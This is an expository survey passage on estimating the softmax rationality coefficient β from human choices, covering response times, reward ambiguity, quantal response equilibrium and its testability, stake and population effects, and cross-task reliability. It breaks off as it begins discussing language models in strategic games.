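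Landolt and colleagues treat β as known and set it to 1 in their main analysis, but they show how to estimate it in an appendix. The planner first asks the household to compare options that pay the same, which reveals the costs multiplied by β. The planner then asks it to compare options with different payments. Since the planner knows the payments, the household's response to them reveals β, and dividing the scaled costs by β gives the costs in money.

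The commuter's choice works the same way. Suppose the log-odds in favour of the main road are 1 without any payment. An employer then offers one pound for each trip on the main road, and the log-odds rise to 2. In terms of choices, the main road's share goes from 73% to 88%. The two observations give

- β × gap = 1
- β × (gap + £1) = 2

Subtracting the first from the second gives a β of 1 per pound, so the gap must be one pound. This removes the ambiguity for this commuter, provided that β stays the same when money enters the choice and the pound simply adds to the value of the road.

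Now suppose that the neighbour's log-odds rise only from 1 to 1.5. The neighbour's β is 0.5 per pound, half the commuter's, and the gap is two pounds. The neighbour may still be as rational as the commuter, but richer, so that a pound matters half as much. In that case both have the same β per unit of utility, and the neighbour cares no more about the roads than the commuter does. The payment lets us infer only the product of a person's β and the value of a pound to that person. Comparing the two people's rationality therefore requires assuming that a pound matters equally to both. The grid operator can compare them in pounds because the aim is to minimise total cost in money, and the operator has already decided to count everyone's pounds equally. That reason does not apply to a psychologist who wants to rank people by rationality.

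The method is also harder to use on people with a low β. Landolt and colleagues bound the error in the estimated costs by a quantity proportional to 1/β. At a β of 0.1 per pound, a one-pound payment moves an even choice only from 50% to 52.5%, so the planner needs many comparisons to measure the response.

To simplify their analysis, Landolt and colleagues use a query in which both options are the same and only the payments differ. The cost then drops out, and the probability of taking the higher payment depends only on β and the difference in pay. But this makes the softmax rule look implausible, because a commuter with a β of 1 per pound would turn down a free pound 27% of the time. Hardly anyone would do this, so such a query would probably give a much higher β than comparisons between real roads. It seems safer to add the payment to a choice that is already difficult, as in the employer's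 offer, which their method also allows.

### Response times

Every remedy so far assumes a particular shape for the noise. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out in *Time Will Tell* that without an assumption about the noise, choice frequencies do not even reveal which of two options a person prefers, meaning which has the higher utility on average over the noise. They describe this problem, which is their starting point, as well known to specialists.

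One example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The person's attitude to risk varies from one occasion to the next, so the lottery's advantage in utility varies between −0.83 and 2.31. It is negative 60% of the time, so the person usually takes the sure payment. Yet the lottery is better by 0.05 on average, because the positive differences are larger on average than the negative ones. The softmax rule assumes symmetric noise, so an analyst who fitted it to these choices would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the sure payment on average.

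Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add data on how long each choice takes. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the paper assumes that the larger the difference in utility at the moment of choice, the shorter the response time. The analyst doesn't need to know the exact curve. Under this assumption, the data reveal a preference for one option if, by every possible deadline, the person is at least as likely to have chosen it as to have chosen the other. The test works because rare but large differences in favour of the other option would show up as quick choices of it. In the lottery example, the quickest choices are all for the lottery but most choices overall are for the sure payment, so neither option passes and the analyst draws no conclusion instead of a wrong one. If the noise is symmetric, as softmax assumes, the test always finds the right preference.

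If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two utility gaps is larger, even if the amount of noise differs between them. Suppose the commuter takes the main road over the back road with probability p. The noisy difference in utility is then below zero with probability 1 − p and, by symmetry, more than twice the gap with the same probability. Differences that large produce the fastest main-road choices, which make up a fraction (1 − p)/p of all main-road choices. The response time at that percentile therefore depends on the gap and not on the noise.

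For example, suppose the commuter takes the main road over the back road 75% of the time and over a ring road 90% of the time. The relevant decision times are the cutoffs for the fastest third of main-road choices in the first comparison and the fastest ninth in the second. If these are 1.5 seconds and 2 seconds, the longer time implies a smaller utility gap in the second comparison, although the commuter chose more consistently there. The ring road must therefore be better than the back road, and the commuter must be less noisy when comparing the ring road with the main road. An analyst who fitted one β to both comparisons would rank the ring road below the back road.

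Response times can therefore partly separate β from the utility gap within one person's choices, but they don't fix the overall scale. If we double every utility and all the noise, and adjust the curve relating utility differences to response times so that each doubled difference takes as long as the original did, we get the same choices at the same speeds. To compare two people, an analyst would have to assume that both take the same time to decide when the utility difference is the same. A commuter who is slow and careful about everything would then seem to have small utility gaps.

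### Ambiguity in the reward itself

Sequential problems have a separate ambiguity, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour even when the analyst knows β. Suppose a driver discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9. If we add 9 to the reward for driving onto a bridge and subtract 10 from the reward for the next step, which takes the driver off it, the driver behaves exactly as before. When the driver decides whether to enter the bridge, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain. This is an example of potential shaping, in which we give each state s any number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to a next state s′, where γ is the discount factor. This shifts the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so the gaps between them don't change.

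Chance outcomes add another ambiguity. If a traffic light is equally likely to be green or red, a reward of 2 for green and 0 for red has the same effect as a reward of 1 for each. Skalse and Abate prove that these are the only two ambiguities in the reward when the analyst knows the probabilities of moving between states, the discount factor and β. This holds whether the softmax rule uses optimal action values or soft ones.

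Neither ambiguity affects β, because neither changes a utility gap. Rescaling a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is best in any environment, but the two rewards for the traffic light are equivalent only while the colours are equally likely. In a city where the light is green 90% of the time, the first is worth 1.8 on average and the second is still worth 1, so the best route could depend on which reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that when agents do not discount exponentially, as people probably don't, their behaviour may not contain enough information to identify the best policy, even in the environment where the analyst observed them.

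In games, a player's reward can remain ambiguous because the opponent never changes its policy. Bergerault and colleagues use the example of rangers and poachers. Suppose rangers patrol a northern area half the time, and poaching there is worth 4 to a poacher when the rangers are away and −2 when they are present, for an average of 1. A second poacher who gets 1 either way would behave identically, however long the rangers watched. But if the rangers moved to the north permanently, the first poacher would face a payoff of −2 there, while the second would still get 1. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a leader (here, the rangers) who only watches responses to a single fixed policy may be unable to find a good policy, even with unlimited data. They propose that the leader vary its policy to learn more. This helps identify the reward but not its scale, and they assume β is given.

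### Rewards and planners

The most serious ambiguity concerns the whole process that leads from what a person wants to what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner, which takes a reward as input and produces a policy. The softmax rule with a particular β is one planner, and perfect maximisation is another. The observer knows exactly what the person does in every situation and wants to find the planner and the reward behind it.

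If any planner is possible, so is any reward. For whatever reward we name, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme cases, all of which fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.
- The person's reward is 1 for each thing they actually do and 0 for everything else, and the planner maximises it at every step.
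- The person's reward is −1 for each thing they actually do and 0 for everything else, and the planner minimises it at every step.

More generally, if a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, reversing both fits it equally well. For the softmax rule, this means replacing β and u with −β and −u. A commuter who takes the main road 88% of the time could have a β of 2 and prefer the main road by 1, or have a β of −2 and prefer the back road by 1, in which case they usually act against their own wishes. Unlike the ambiguity of scale, this one leaves even the order of the commuter's preferences undetermined.

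Some of the earlier remedies don't resolve this ambiguity. The weights θ and −θ have the same length, so normalising them doesn't distinguish the two, and Virk and colleagues simply assume a positive temperature. Payments give better evidence of the sign, because if the commuter takes the main road more often when it pays a pound, β is positive, provided that the commuter wants the pound. Someone defending the reversed pair could still reply that the commuter also dislikes money and is equally bad at avoiding it, and nothing in the commuter's choices would refute this.

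The natural answer is that the reversed story is absurd and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that simplicity doesn't help. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
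2. Each of the three extreme pairs takes very little code to construct from the behaviour. So all three are close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing a pair only requires two minus signs. So the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

They also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the extreme ones. It has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number can shift the price the person will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that the same person's judgments can change with the order of the questions.

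One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. In some languages, the reasonable pair is a single character and every alternative is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The restriction seems fair, since a language designed to make the right answer short would have the answer built in.

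The conjecture is more open to doubt. People's behaviour comes from brains that have something like goals and ways of pursuing them, so the shortest description of the behaviour might well include those goals. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as the extreme ones. But we still could not use simplicity to choose it over them, because the second and third steps do not depend on the conjecture.

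Another reply is that people infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that if behaviour and simplicity are not enough, people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be deduced from what is. One could also try to derive the assumptions from evolution, by treating apparent biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely difficult in practice and that people's goals differ from what evolution selects for.

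They think fairly weak assumptions might be enough to solve the problem. One approach they mention starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic errors. Requiring β to be positive is an even weaker assumption, and it rules out the reversed softmax pair. Assuming a positive β is reasonable for a commuter who knows both roads well. But if the commuter has misread the map and takes the slower road every morning by mistake, the assumption leads the analyst to conclude that the commuter likes the slower road.

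## Quantal response equilibrium and what a good fit shows

In a laboratory game the experimenter sets the payoffs, so an analyst can estimate β per unit of money. But the value of an action also depends on what the other players do, and their choices are noisy too. In McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium, each player uses beliefs about the others to calculate the expected payoff of each action, then chooses by the softmax rule. In equilibrium, those beliefs match the others' actual choice probabilities.

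In a lopsided version of matching pennies, the matcher wins 4 if both players show heads and 1 if both show tails. The mismatcher wins 1 if the coins differ. Every other payoff is zero.

Suppose β is 1 and the matcher expects the mismatcher to show heads 39% of the time. Heads is then worth 4 × 0.39 = 1.56 to the matcher and tails is worth 0.61. The gap is 0.95, so the matcher shows heads 72% of the time. If the mismatcher expects this, heads is worth 0.28 to the mismatcher and tails 0.72, so the mismatcher shows heads 39% of the time, as the matcher expected. Both beliefs are correct, so this is an equilibrium. If the matcher had expected 50% instead, the matcher would have shown heads 82% of the time. The mismatcher would have responded by showing heads 35% of the time, so the matcher's belief would have been wrong.

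The table gives the equilibrium for several values of β.

| β | matcher shows heads | mismatcher shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 46% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2.14 | 71% | 29% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| infinite (Nash equilibrium) | 50% | 20% |

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. In matching pennies, the matcher must therefore show heads exactly half the time, since otherwise the mismatcher would always show one side. Raising the matcher's prize for matching on heads from 4 to 40 would not change how often the matcher shows heads. But *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites several experiments in which players chose an action more often when its payoff was higher, as quantal response equilibrium predicts.

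Such an equilibrium always exists, because softmax probabilities change continuously with beliefs. Some games have several equilibria at the same β. Analysts then usually follow the branch that starts from random play at β = 0. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, in almost every game, this branch leads to a single Nash equilibrium as β grows.

A higher β never lowers the average payoff of a lone agent with fixed payoffs, but it can lower payoffs in a game when every player's β rises. As β rises from 1 to 10, the matcher's average winnings fall from 1.30 to 0.81 and the mismatcher's fall slightly, from 0.55 to 0.54. The matcher wins less because the mismatcher gets better at avoiding heads.

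### Estimating the coefficient

The usual method is maximum likelihood. The analyst picks a value of β, solves for the equilibrium and calculates how probable the observed play would be if the players followed it. The estimate is the β that makes the observed play most probable. Suppose the matcher shows heads in 70 of 100 rounds and the mismatcher in 30. The best fit is at about β = 2.14, where this record is about six times as probable as at β = 1 and more than 400 times as probable as at β = 10.

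Solving for the equilibrium is slow in large games, so some analysts calculate each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed play, treat those payoffs as fixed and fit an ordinary softmax rule. If the observed play is exactly a softmax equilibrium, both methods give the same β. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, show how much the two estimates can differ otherwise. They used a 1995 experiment by Ochs with the payoffs of the coin game above, rescaled as in McKelvey and Palfrey so that each player's largest payoff is about 1.11.

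| Rounds | matcher's heads | mismatcher's heads | β from equilibrium | β from shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

For the last four rounds, the first method gives an infinite β, which means perfect maximisation, and the shortcut gives a β of 0, which means random choice. The first estimate is infinite because the observed play is close to the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 20%. But the matcher showed heads slightly less than half the time, so the mismatcher would have done better with heads. The matcher would also have done better with heads, yet both players showed tails more often. Bland and Turocy prove that the shortcut picks the β at which softmax players would earn the same total payoff as the real ones. In these rounds the players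 earned less in total than they would have by choosing at random, so the closest the shortcut can get is a β of 0. Four rounds are very little data, but more would not necessarily help, because the shortcut can give 0 however close play is to the Nash equilibrium.

The rescaling also affects the fit. It multiplied the matcher's payoffs by 0.28 and the mismatcher's by 1.11, which changes the predictions because the model gives both players the same β. Multiplying both by the same number would only have changed the units of β. In the original units, the matcher's predicted share of heads can reach 73% for some β, but in the rescaled units it never exceeds 62%. Using a single β for both players therefore assumes that we can compare one player's winnings with the other's.

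### Disturbances that fit any play

In the general definition of a quantal response equilibrium, the random disturbances that players add to expected payoffs can have distributions other than the Gumbel distribution behind the softmax rule, as long as they average zero. By the early 2000s, researchers had fitted these equilibria to data from auction, bargaining and many other experiments, and often took the close fit as strong support for the theory.

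Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that under the general definition, any pattern of play that gives every action positive probability is an equilibrium for some choice of disturbances. This holds for any finite game in which the players choose their actions simultaneously. The disturbances can be independent across actions or have the same distribution for every action, but the theorem does not guarantee both at once.

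The proof starts from the observed play. If we hold the opponents' play fixed, each of a player's actions has a known expected payoff, so the player faces an ordinary choice between them. We then find disturbances that produce the player's observed choices. Once we have done this for every player, their responses reproduce the play from which we calculated the payoffs, so that play is an equilibrium.

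Goeree and colleagues give simple versions of the construction for two actions. Suppose that one action has a payoff of 1 and the other has a payoff of 2, and that the player chooses the worse one 90% of the time. Independent disturbances with different distributions can produce this behavior. The better action gets no disturbance, while the worse one gets +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The average disturbance is zero, but 90% of the time it raises the worse action's payoff to 3, above the better action's 2.

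Disturbances with identical distributions can do the same. For example, the better action's disturbance could be uniform between −10 and 10, and the worse action's could be 2 higher, wrapping round to the bottom of the range when it would go past 10. Both disturbances are then uniform over the same range, but the worse action's is 2 higher nine times in ten.

With more actions, Haile and colleagues order them and give the earlier ones much larger disturbances. The player chooses the first action whenever its disturbance is positive, which happens exactly as often as the player was observed to choose it. When the first disturbance is negative, the player chooses the second action if its disturbance is positive, and so on down the list.

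The construction works only if the analyst can choose the disturbances after seeing the data, so it does not work for the softmax rule, which requires independent disturbances that all have the same Gumbel distribution. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in one game, however many times people play it, is informative only to the extent that the analyst's further assumptions could have failed. They do not present the theorem as a criticism of the equilibrium concept.

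They suggest comparing related games instead. Suppose a player who can choose A, B or C takes C 10% of the time. If we remove B, the player sometimes takes C over A, and if we remove A, the player sometimes takes C over B. The frequencies of these two choices cannot add up to more than 110%, because C beats both A and B only 10% of the time. The test works for any distribution of disturbances, provided that removing an action leaves the payoffs and disturbances of the others unchanged. This condition is easiest to meet when the opponent's play doesn't depend on which actions the player has.

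### Restrictions that make the theory testable

Goeree and colleagues, who had seen an early draft of the theorem, proposed restricting how players respond to payoffs. Their regular quantal response equilibrium has four conditions. Every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. If one action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often. The player also chooses an action with a higher expected payoff more often than one with a lower expected payoff. This last condition rules out both constructions above.

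In the coin game, these conditions require the matcher to show heads at least half the time and the mismatcher to show heads between 20% and 50% of the time, which leaves 15% of the possible combinations. Goeree and colleagues calculate a similar figure, 16.7%, for a version with different payoffs. They also prove that, in games of this type, raising the matcher's prize for heads always makes the matcher show heads more often. So the theory's main success in these experiments does not depend on the softmax formula.

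It also does not depend on β, which appears in none of the four conditions. An experiment that confirms these conditions shows that players choose better actions more often, but not that one number describes how much more often.

A model can also be stricter than the regular equilibrium but less strict than softmax. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) also requires that all players respond to payoffs in the same way, that only differences in payoff matter, and that relabeling the actions doesn't affect behavior. In games with two actions per player, this means the player with more at stake must lean further towards one action. In the coin game, these requirements cut the allowed combinations from 15% to about 8%. On existing experiments, the model did nearly as well as the regular equilibrium while making much more precise predictions.

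The softmax equilibrium with a single β is far more restrictive, since it allows only the combinations on one curve. If the matcher shows heads 60% of the time, the mismatcher must show heads either 49% of the time, with a β of 0.28, or 21% of the time, with a β of about 6.6. If enough rounds were played to establish that the mismatcher's true frequency was 35%, the result would be consistent with the regular equilibrium but not with softmax with a single β.

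How strongly a good fit supports softmax still depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper. Players who are even moderately precise almost never use one of the actions, and varying β can then produce almost any split between the other two in which the Nash action is at least as common as the alternative. A good fit in that game is therefore weak evidence for softmax. Haile and colleagues recommend working out the whole range of play a model could produce before interpreting how well it fits.

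### What the assumed errors contribute

If the mismatcher shows heads 35% of the time, an analyst could keep the softmax rule and give each player a separate β. The matcher's would be 0.54 and the mismatcher's 3.1, so the mismatcher would look almost six times as rational. Goeree and colleagues show that two coefficients can reproduce any regular equilibrium of a game like this one, so allowing separate coefficients removes the sharp prediction that made softmax testable. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found in 2000 that one β for both players did not fit real data from games of this kind, and proposed separate ones, according to Haile and colleagues.

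A β of 3.1 for both players also fits the same play if a prize of 4 is worth only 2.2 times as much to the matcher as a prize of 1. This is plausible because many people care less about each extra unit of money as the amounts grow. In 2003, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey fitted play in another asymmetric version of matching pennies by adding risk aversion to the model. The matcher is less rational than the mismatcher under the first account but equally rational under the second, and the observed frequencies in this one game are not enough to determine which is right.

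Changing the error distribution can also change how β responds to the stakes. Goeree and colleagues describe a model in which errors multiply payoffs instead of adding to them. The probability of an action is then proportional to its payoff raised to some power. A power of 1 gives Luce's ratio rule, under which the player takes the better action 67% of the time whether the payoffs are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. An analyst who fitted the softmax rule would get a β of 0.69 with the small payoffs and 0.069 with the large ones, and might conclude that higher stakes had made the player less rational. In a 2002 experiment, Laury and Holt raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred dollars and found that choices did not become less variable. Goeree and colleagues report that the multiplicative form fitted these choices better.

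Friedman and Mauersberger call the softmax form "somewhat arbitrary" but praise its precise predictions. Because softmax with one β can fail a test, the theorem of Haile and colleagues leaves only a weaker objection to it. When softmax passes, the result supports its assumptions about payoffs, errors and beliefs taken together. But β is a coefficient of the model those assumptions define, and a different model that fits equally well may have no such coefficient, or one with a different meaning.

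The disturbances can reflect differences in people's circumstances rather than errors, as with the commuter who took the back road for petrol. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, give the example of a vaccination game between healthcare workers and the general public. Each individual knows their own underlying health but only the distribution of other people's health conditions, and makes the best choice. The model's β of 0.5 describes how much people's circumstances vary. In the regular version, by contrast, payoffs are fixed and the randomness reflects bounded rationality.

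### Predicting play in new games

Estimating a model on some games and using it to predict others is a harder test than fit. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this with ten published data sets, containing 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games that people played without repetition. They converted all payoffs to expected cents so that β would have the same units throughout. They then split the games at random into ten parts, fitted each model to nine and scored it by the probability it gave to the choices in the tenth, so its coefficients were never fitted to the games used to score it. They did this for each of the ten parts and repeated the whole procedure with ten different splits.

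One of the models was the softmax equilibrium with a single β. Others assumed that people take only a few steps of strategic reasoning: a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 play, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 play or to a mixture of the lower levels. The quantal level-k model combines these steps with softmax responses. A Nash equilibrium model needed some random choice added, because in 82% of the games every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that a participant chose.

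On some data sets, the softmax equilibrium predicted better than the models with limited reasoning and no softmax errors, but it predicted worse on others, including the combined one. The quantal level-k model was the strongest overall. With five coefficients, it made the held-out choices about 10^109 times as probable as random choice did. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a model that did better, at about 10^110, with only two coefficients: one β shared by everyone above level 0 and an average number of reasoning steps. Nash equilibrium did poorly, with random choice making up well over half of its best predictions.

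Models that fit the data well did not reliably predict well. A model's rank on the games used for fitting matched its rank on the held-out games only 45% of the time. One variant ranked fifth on the fitting games and fourteenth on the held-out games.

The best estimate of β in the two-coefficient model was 0.20 per 1 cent of payoff. At that value, a player above level 0 takes the better of two actions 73% of the time when their payoffs differ by 5 cents. But the model also puts a third of the population at level 0, where choices do not depend on payoffs. If the model left out that group, β would also have to account for their random choices.

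The quantal level-k model is an example of such a substitution. It has separate coefficients for how precisely level-1 players respond and for how precisely level-2 players think they do. The estimates were 0.16 and 0.05, which taken literally means that level-2 players greatly underestimate level-1 players' precision. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players were instead allowing for some level-0 opponents, which the model could represent only through a low β. When they built models that let players respond to a mixture of lower levels, the models predicted well without a separate coefficient for mistaken beliefs. They believe that people really do reason in a limited number of steps, but are less sure that people really make softmax errors. Softmax may simply approximate behaviour better than assuming that all mistakes are equally likely.

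## Whether a fitted value carries over between tasks and agents

Wright and Leyton-Brown's two-coefficient model used one β for 142 games and predicted play in unseen games well, so a single β can be a useful average. If β is also a stable trait, fitting each game separately should give roughly the same value. The simplest test is to change only the size of the payoffs in a game.

### The same game at different stakes

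McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber ran this test in 2000, in eight sessions with 12 Caltech students each. The students played lopsided versions of matching pennies, each for 50 rounds. In game A, the matcher wins 9 if both players show heads and 1 if both show tails, while the mismatcher wins 1 if the coins differ. Game B multiplies the mismatcher's payoffs by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. These changes don't affect the Nash equilibrium, in which the matcher shows heads 50% of the time and the mismatcher 10%. Game D is game A with a top prize of 4 instead of 9.

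The table compares the students' play with the softmax equilibrium predictions for each game, using the game C estimate of β = 1.97 throughout. Each pair of percentages gives the matcher's share of heads and then the mismatcher's.

| Game | Actual play | Best-fitting β | Prediction at β = 1.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64%, 24% | 5.38 | 86%, 19% |
| B | 63%, 24% | 0.75 | 62%, 13% |
| C | 59%, 26% | 1.97 | 63%, 11% |
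| D | 55%, 33% | 7.33 | 72%, 30% |

With a constant β, the matcher should show heads 24 percentage points less often in game B than in game A, because a mismatcher with more at stake gets better at avoiding heads. The actual drop was about one point. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested four predictions about the effect of payoff size, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The students played games A and B almost identically, yet the best-fitting β is seven times as high in A. In game A, a low β predicts that the matcher will show heads far too often, and only a high β brings the prediction down towards 64%. In game B, the mismatcher's larger payoffs bring it down even when β is low. The difference between the two estimates therefore comes almost entirely from the payoffs in the formula rather than the students' behaviour.

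If players ignored the stakes, multiplying every payoff by four would leave their choices unchanged and cut the fitted β to a quarter. β would then fall from 5.38 in game A to 1.35 in game C, whereas a stable β would stay at 5.38. The actual estimate for game C is 1.97, which is much closer to 1.35.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also fitted a rival model in which players follow the Nash equilibrium part of the time and choose at random otherwise. It fitted better than the softmax equilibrium in games A, C and D. Its one coefficient is the share of Nash play, and the shares that match the mismatchers' choices in the four games are 65%, 64%, 61% and 57%. It varies far less than β, which changes by a factor of almost ten. But the rival model always predicts that the matcher will show heads half the time. In every game the matcher showed heads more often, as the softmax equilibrium predicts.

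McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber proposed keeping the softmax rule but giving each person a different β. This could explain why stakes seem to matter so little. Suppose half the players choose at random and the other half almost always take the better action. Together they take it about 75% of the time, whether its payoff is higher by 1 or by 4. An analyst who fits one β to all of them will get about 1.1 when the difference is 1 and 0.27 when it is 4, even though no player's β has changed.

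### One coefficient for a mixed population

Golman proves that a single β fitted to a mixed population is lower than the population's average β. The result applies to a choice between two actions where everyone faces the same gap in expected payoff. Write q(β × gap) for the softmax probability that a player with coefficient β takes the better action. For two players with coefficients β₁ and β₂, the pooled share of better choices is

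s = ½ q(β₁ × gap) + ½ q(β₂ × gap)

and the single β that reproduces this share is

β = log(s / (1 − s)) / gap

For positive x, the curve q(x) flattens as it approaches 1. Raising β from 2 to 3 therefore adds fewer correct choices than lowering it from 2 to 1 removes. The pooled share is lower than it would be if both players had the average β, so the β that reproduces it is also lower than the average. That β equals the average only if both players have the same β.

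Take one player with a β of 1 and another with a β of 3, for an average of 2.

| Gap | Player with β = 1 | Player with β = 3 | Pooled share | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 57% | 55% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 95% | above 99.9% | 98% | 1.2 |
| 10 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 1.1 |

At small gaps the curve is nearly straight, so the bias almost disappears. At large gaps the player with a β of 3 makes hardly any mistakes, so nearly all the pooled mistakes come from the other player. Golman proves that the fitted β approaches the lowest β in the population as the gap grows.

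The bias also affects comparisons between groups. If everyone in one group has a β of 2, and a second group is split evenly between 1 and 3, the two groups have the same average. But at a gap of 1, the analyst will report 2 for the first group and 1.7 for the second. The second group does make more mistakes on this task, but if β measures rationality, its members are just as rational on average.

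Golman applies the result to a 1972 experiment by Guyer and Rapoport. In one of their games, one action pays exactly 1 more than the other whatever the opponent does, and players chose it 90% of the time. If all players share a single β, it is log 9, or about 2.2, because the odds of choosing the better action are 9 to 1. If instead half of the players have a low β and half have a high one, the low group must choose the better action at least 80% of the time, even if the high group always chooses it. The low group's β must therefore be at least log 4, or about 1.4, while the high group's β could be arbitrarily large given these data.

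For example, the low group could have a β of about 1.39 and the high group a β of about 461. If we divide all the payoffs by 100, the high group still takes the better action 99% of the time, while the low group does little better than chance. The pooled share falls to 75%, so the single β fitted to both groups rises from 2.2 to 108, even though none of the people have changed.

This population is extreme, but Golman proves a more general result. Whatever β an analyst finds in one game, some mixed population would produce that value there and any other chosen value in some other game. An estimate from one game therefore doesn't limit the estimate from another unless we know how much people differ. The data still support the weaker prediction that players should make the mistake at least 10% of the time in the scaled-down game, because reducing the payoffs should not reduce mistakes.

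The proof covers the case of two actions. For more than two, Golman simulated 8,013 mixed populations and found that the fitted β was below the population's average β in 93% of them. Across all the simulations, the fitted β was 85% of the average.

### Allowing each player a separate coefficient

If β varies from game to game because people differ, a model that allows for those differences should fit many games at once. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) tested this in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* with 74 students at Caltech and UCLA, who played 17 games once each.

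When β was fitted to each game separately, it was between 0.03 and 0.98 per point in 15 games and infinite in the other two. The best single value for all 17 games was 0.10. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that β was the same in every game, although the single value achieved about 70% of the separate values' improvement over random choice. Rogers and colleagues caution that the estimates are hard to compare directly, because the same change in β has a larger effect in games where the payoffs are further apart.

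They then let β vary uniformly across players, with everyone knowing the range. This did not improve the fit significantly in any single game. When they fitted all the games together, it raised the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data) by 9, while using a separate β for each game raised it by 58. Differences between people therefore explain only a small part of the variation between games, at least if β is uniformly distributed. A uniform distribution cannot represent a mix of random and near-perfect players, the kind of population that produces Golman's largest effects.

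Letting β differ between players improved the fit more when Rogers and colleagues also changed the players' assumed beliefs. In their truncated model, a player at level k has a β of γ × k, where γ is a constant. Each player believes that everyone else is at a lower level, so players with a higher β also have more accurate beliefs. This model fitted better than the standard softmax equilibrium in 15 of the 17 games. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber had also changed the players' beliefs, by assuming that each player thinks everyone else shares that player's β. Once beliefs vary too, an estimate of how strongly someone responds to payoffs depends on what the analyst assumes that person believes.

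β can also fail to carry over between decisions within one game. The same students played a betting game in which one player sometimes knew that a bet would lose and sometimes knew that it would win. They took the losing bet 5.5% of the time and turned down the winning one 3.3% of the time. The β that best fitted the whole game, 0.23, predicts error rates of 13% and 21%. Other decisions in the game require working out what the opponent knows, and a β low enough to fit those is too low for the obvious ones. The truncated model predicts error rates of about 5% for both.

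### The same people on different tasks

These studies fitted β to groups. To find out whether β is a trait, researchers need to estimate it for each person on several tasks. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave five tasks to 548 people in the UK. In one, people chose among four doors whose chances of reward and punishment kept changing. The others involved exploring slot machines, choosing between gambles and sure amounts, deciding whether a reward was worth the mental effort, and judging the direction of moving dots.

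Pike and colleagues fitted people's choices with models that included β or a similar coefficient. When 115 people repeated the tasks two weeks later, the coefficients showed good to excellent reliability. People who chose erratically the first time tended to do so again.

The coefficients agreed much less across tasks. The strongest correlation between any two β-like coefficients had a magnitude of 0.23. Fitting the two tasks together, which allows for estimation error, raised it to about 0.35, so a person's β on one task accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in β on the other. Different units can't explain the weak relationship, because changing units doesn't affect a correlation. Still, only the β-like coefficients were related across tasks. Learning rates, which describe how quickly people update their expectations, were unrelated across tasks.

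These results suggest that a person's β is stable within a particular task, but that only a small part of it carries over to other tasks. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* offers a possible reason, arguing that the same coefficient can capture different mental processes in different tasks. For example, a low β might reflect forgetting in the door task and careless arithmetic in the choices between gambles, and there is no reason to expect a forgetful person to be careless with numbers.

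### Language models in games

Researchers have also fitted these models to large language models, which are convenient to test because they can play the same game many times with no memory of earlier plays. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 language models in 13 games, with 30 plays of each game. They used the truncated model, in which a level-k player's β is γ × k. For each game they estimated γ and the average level, τ, so the average β is γ × τ.

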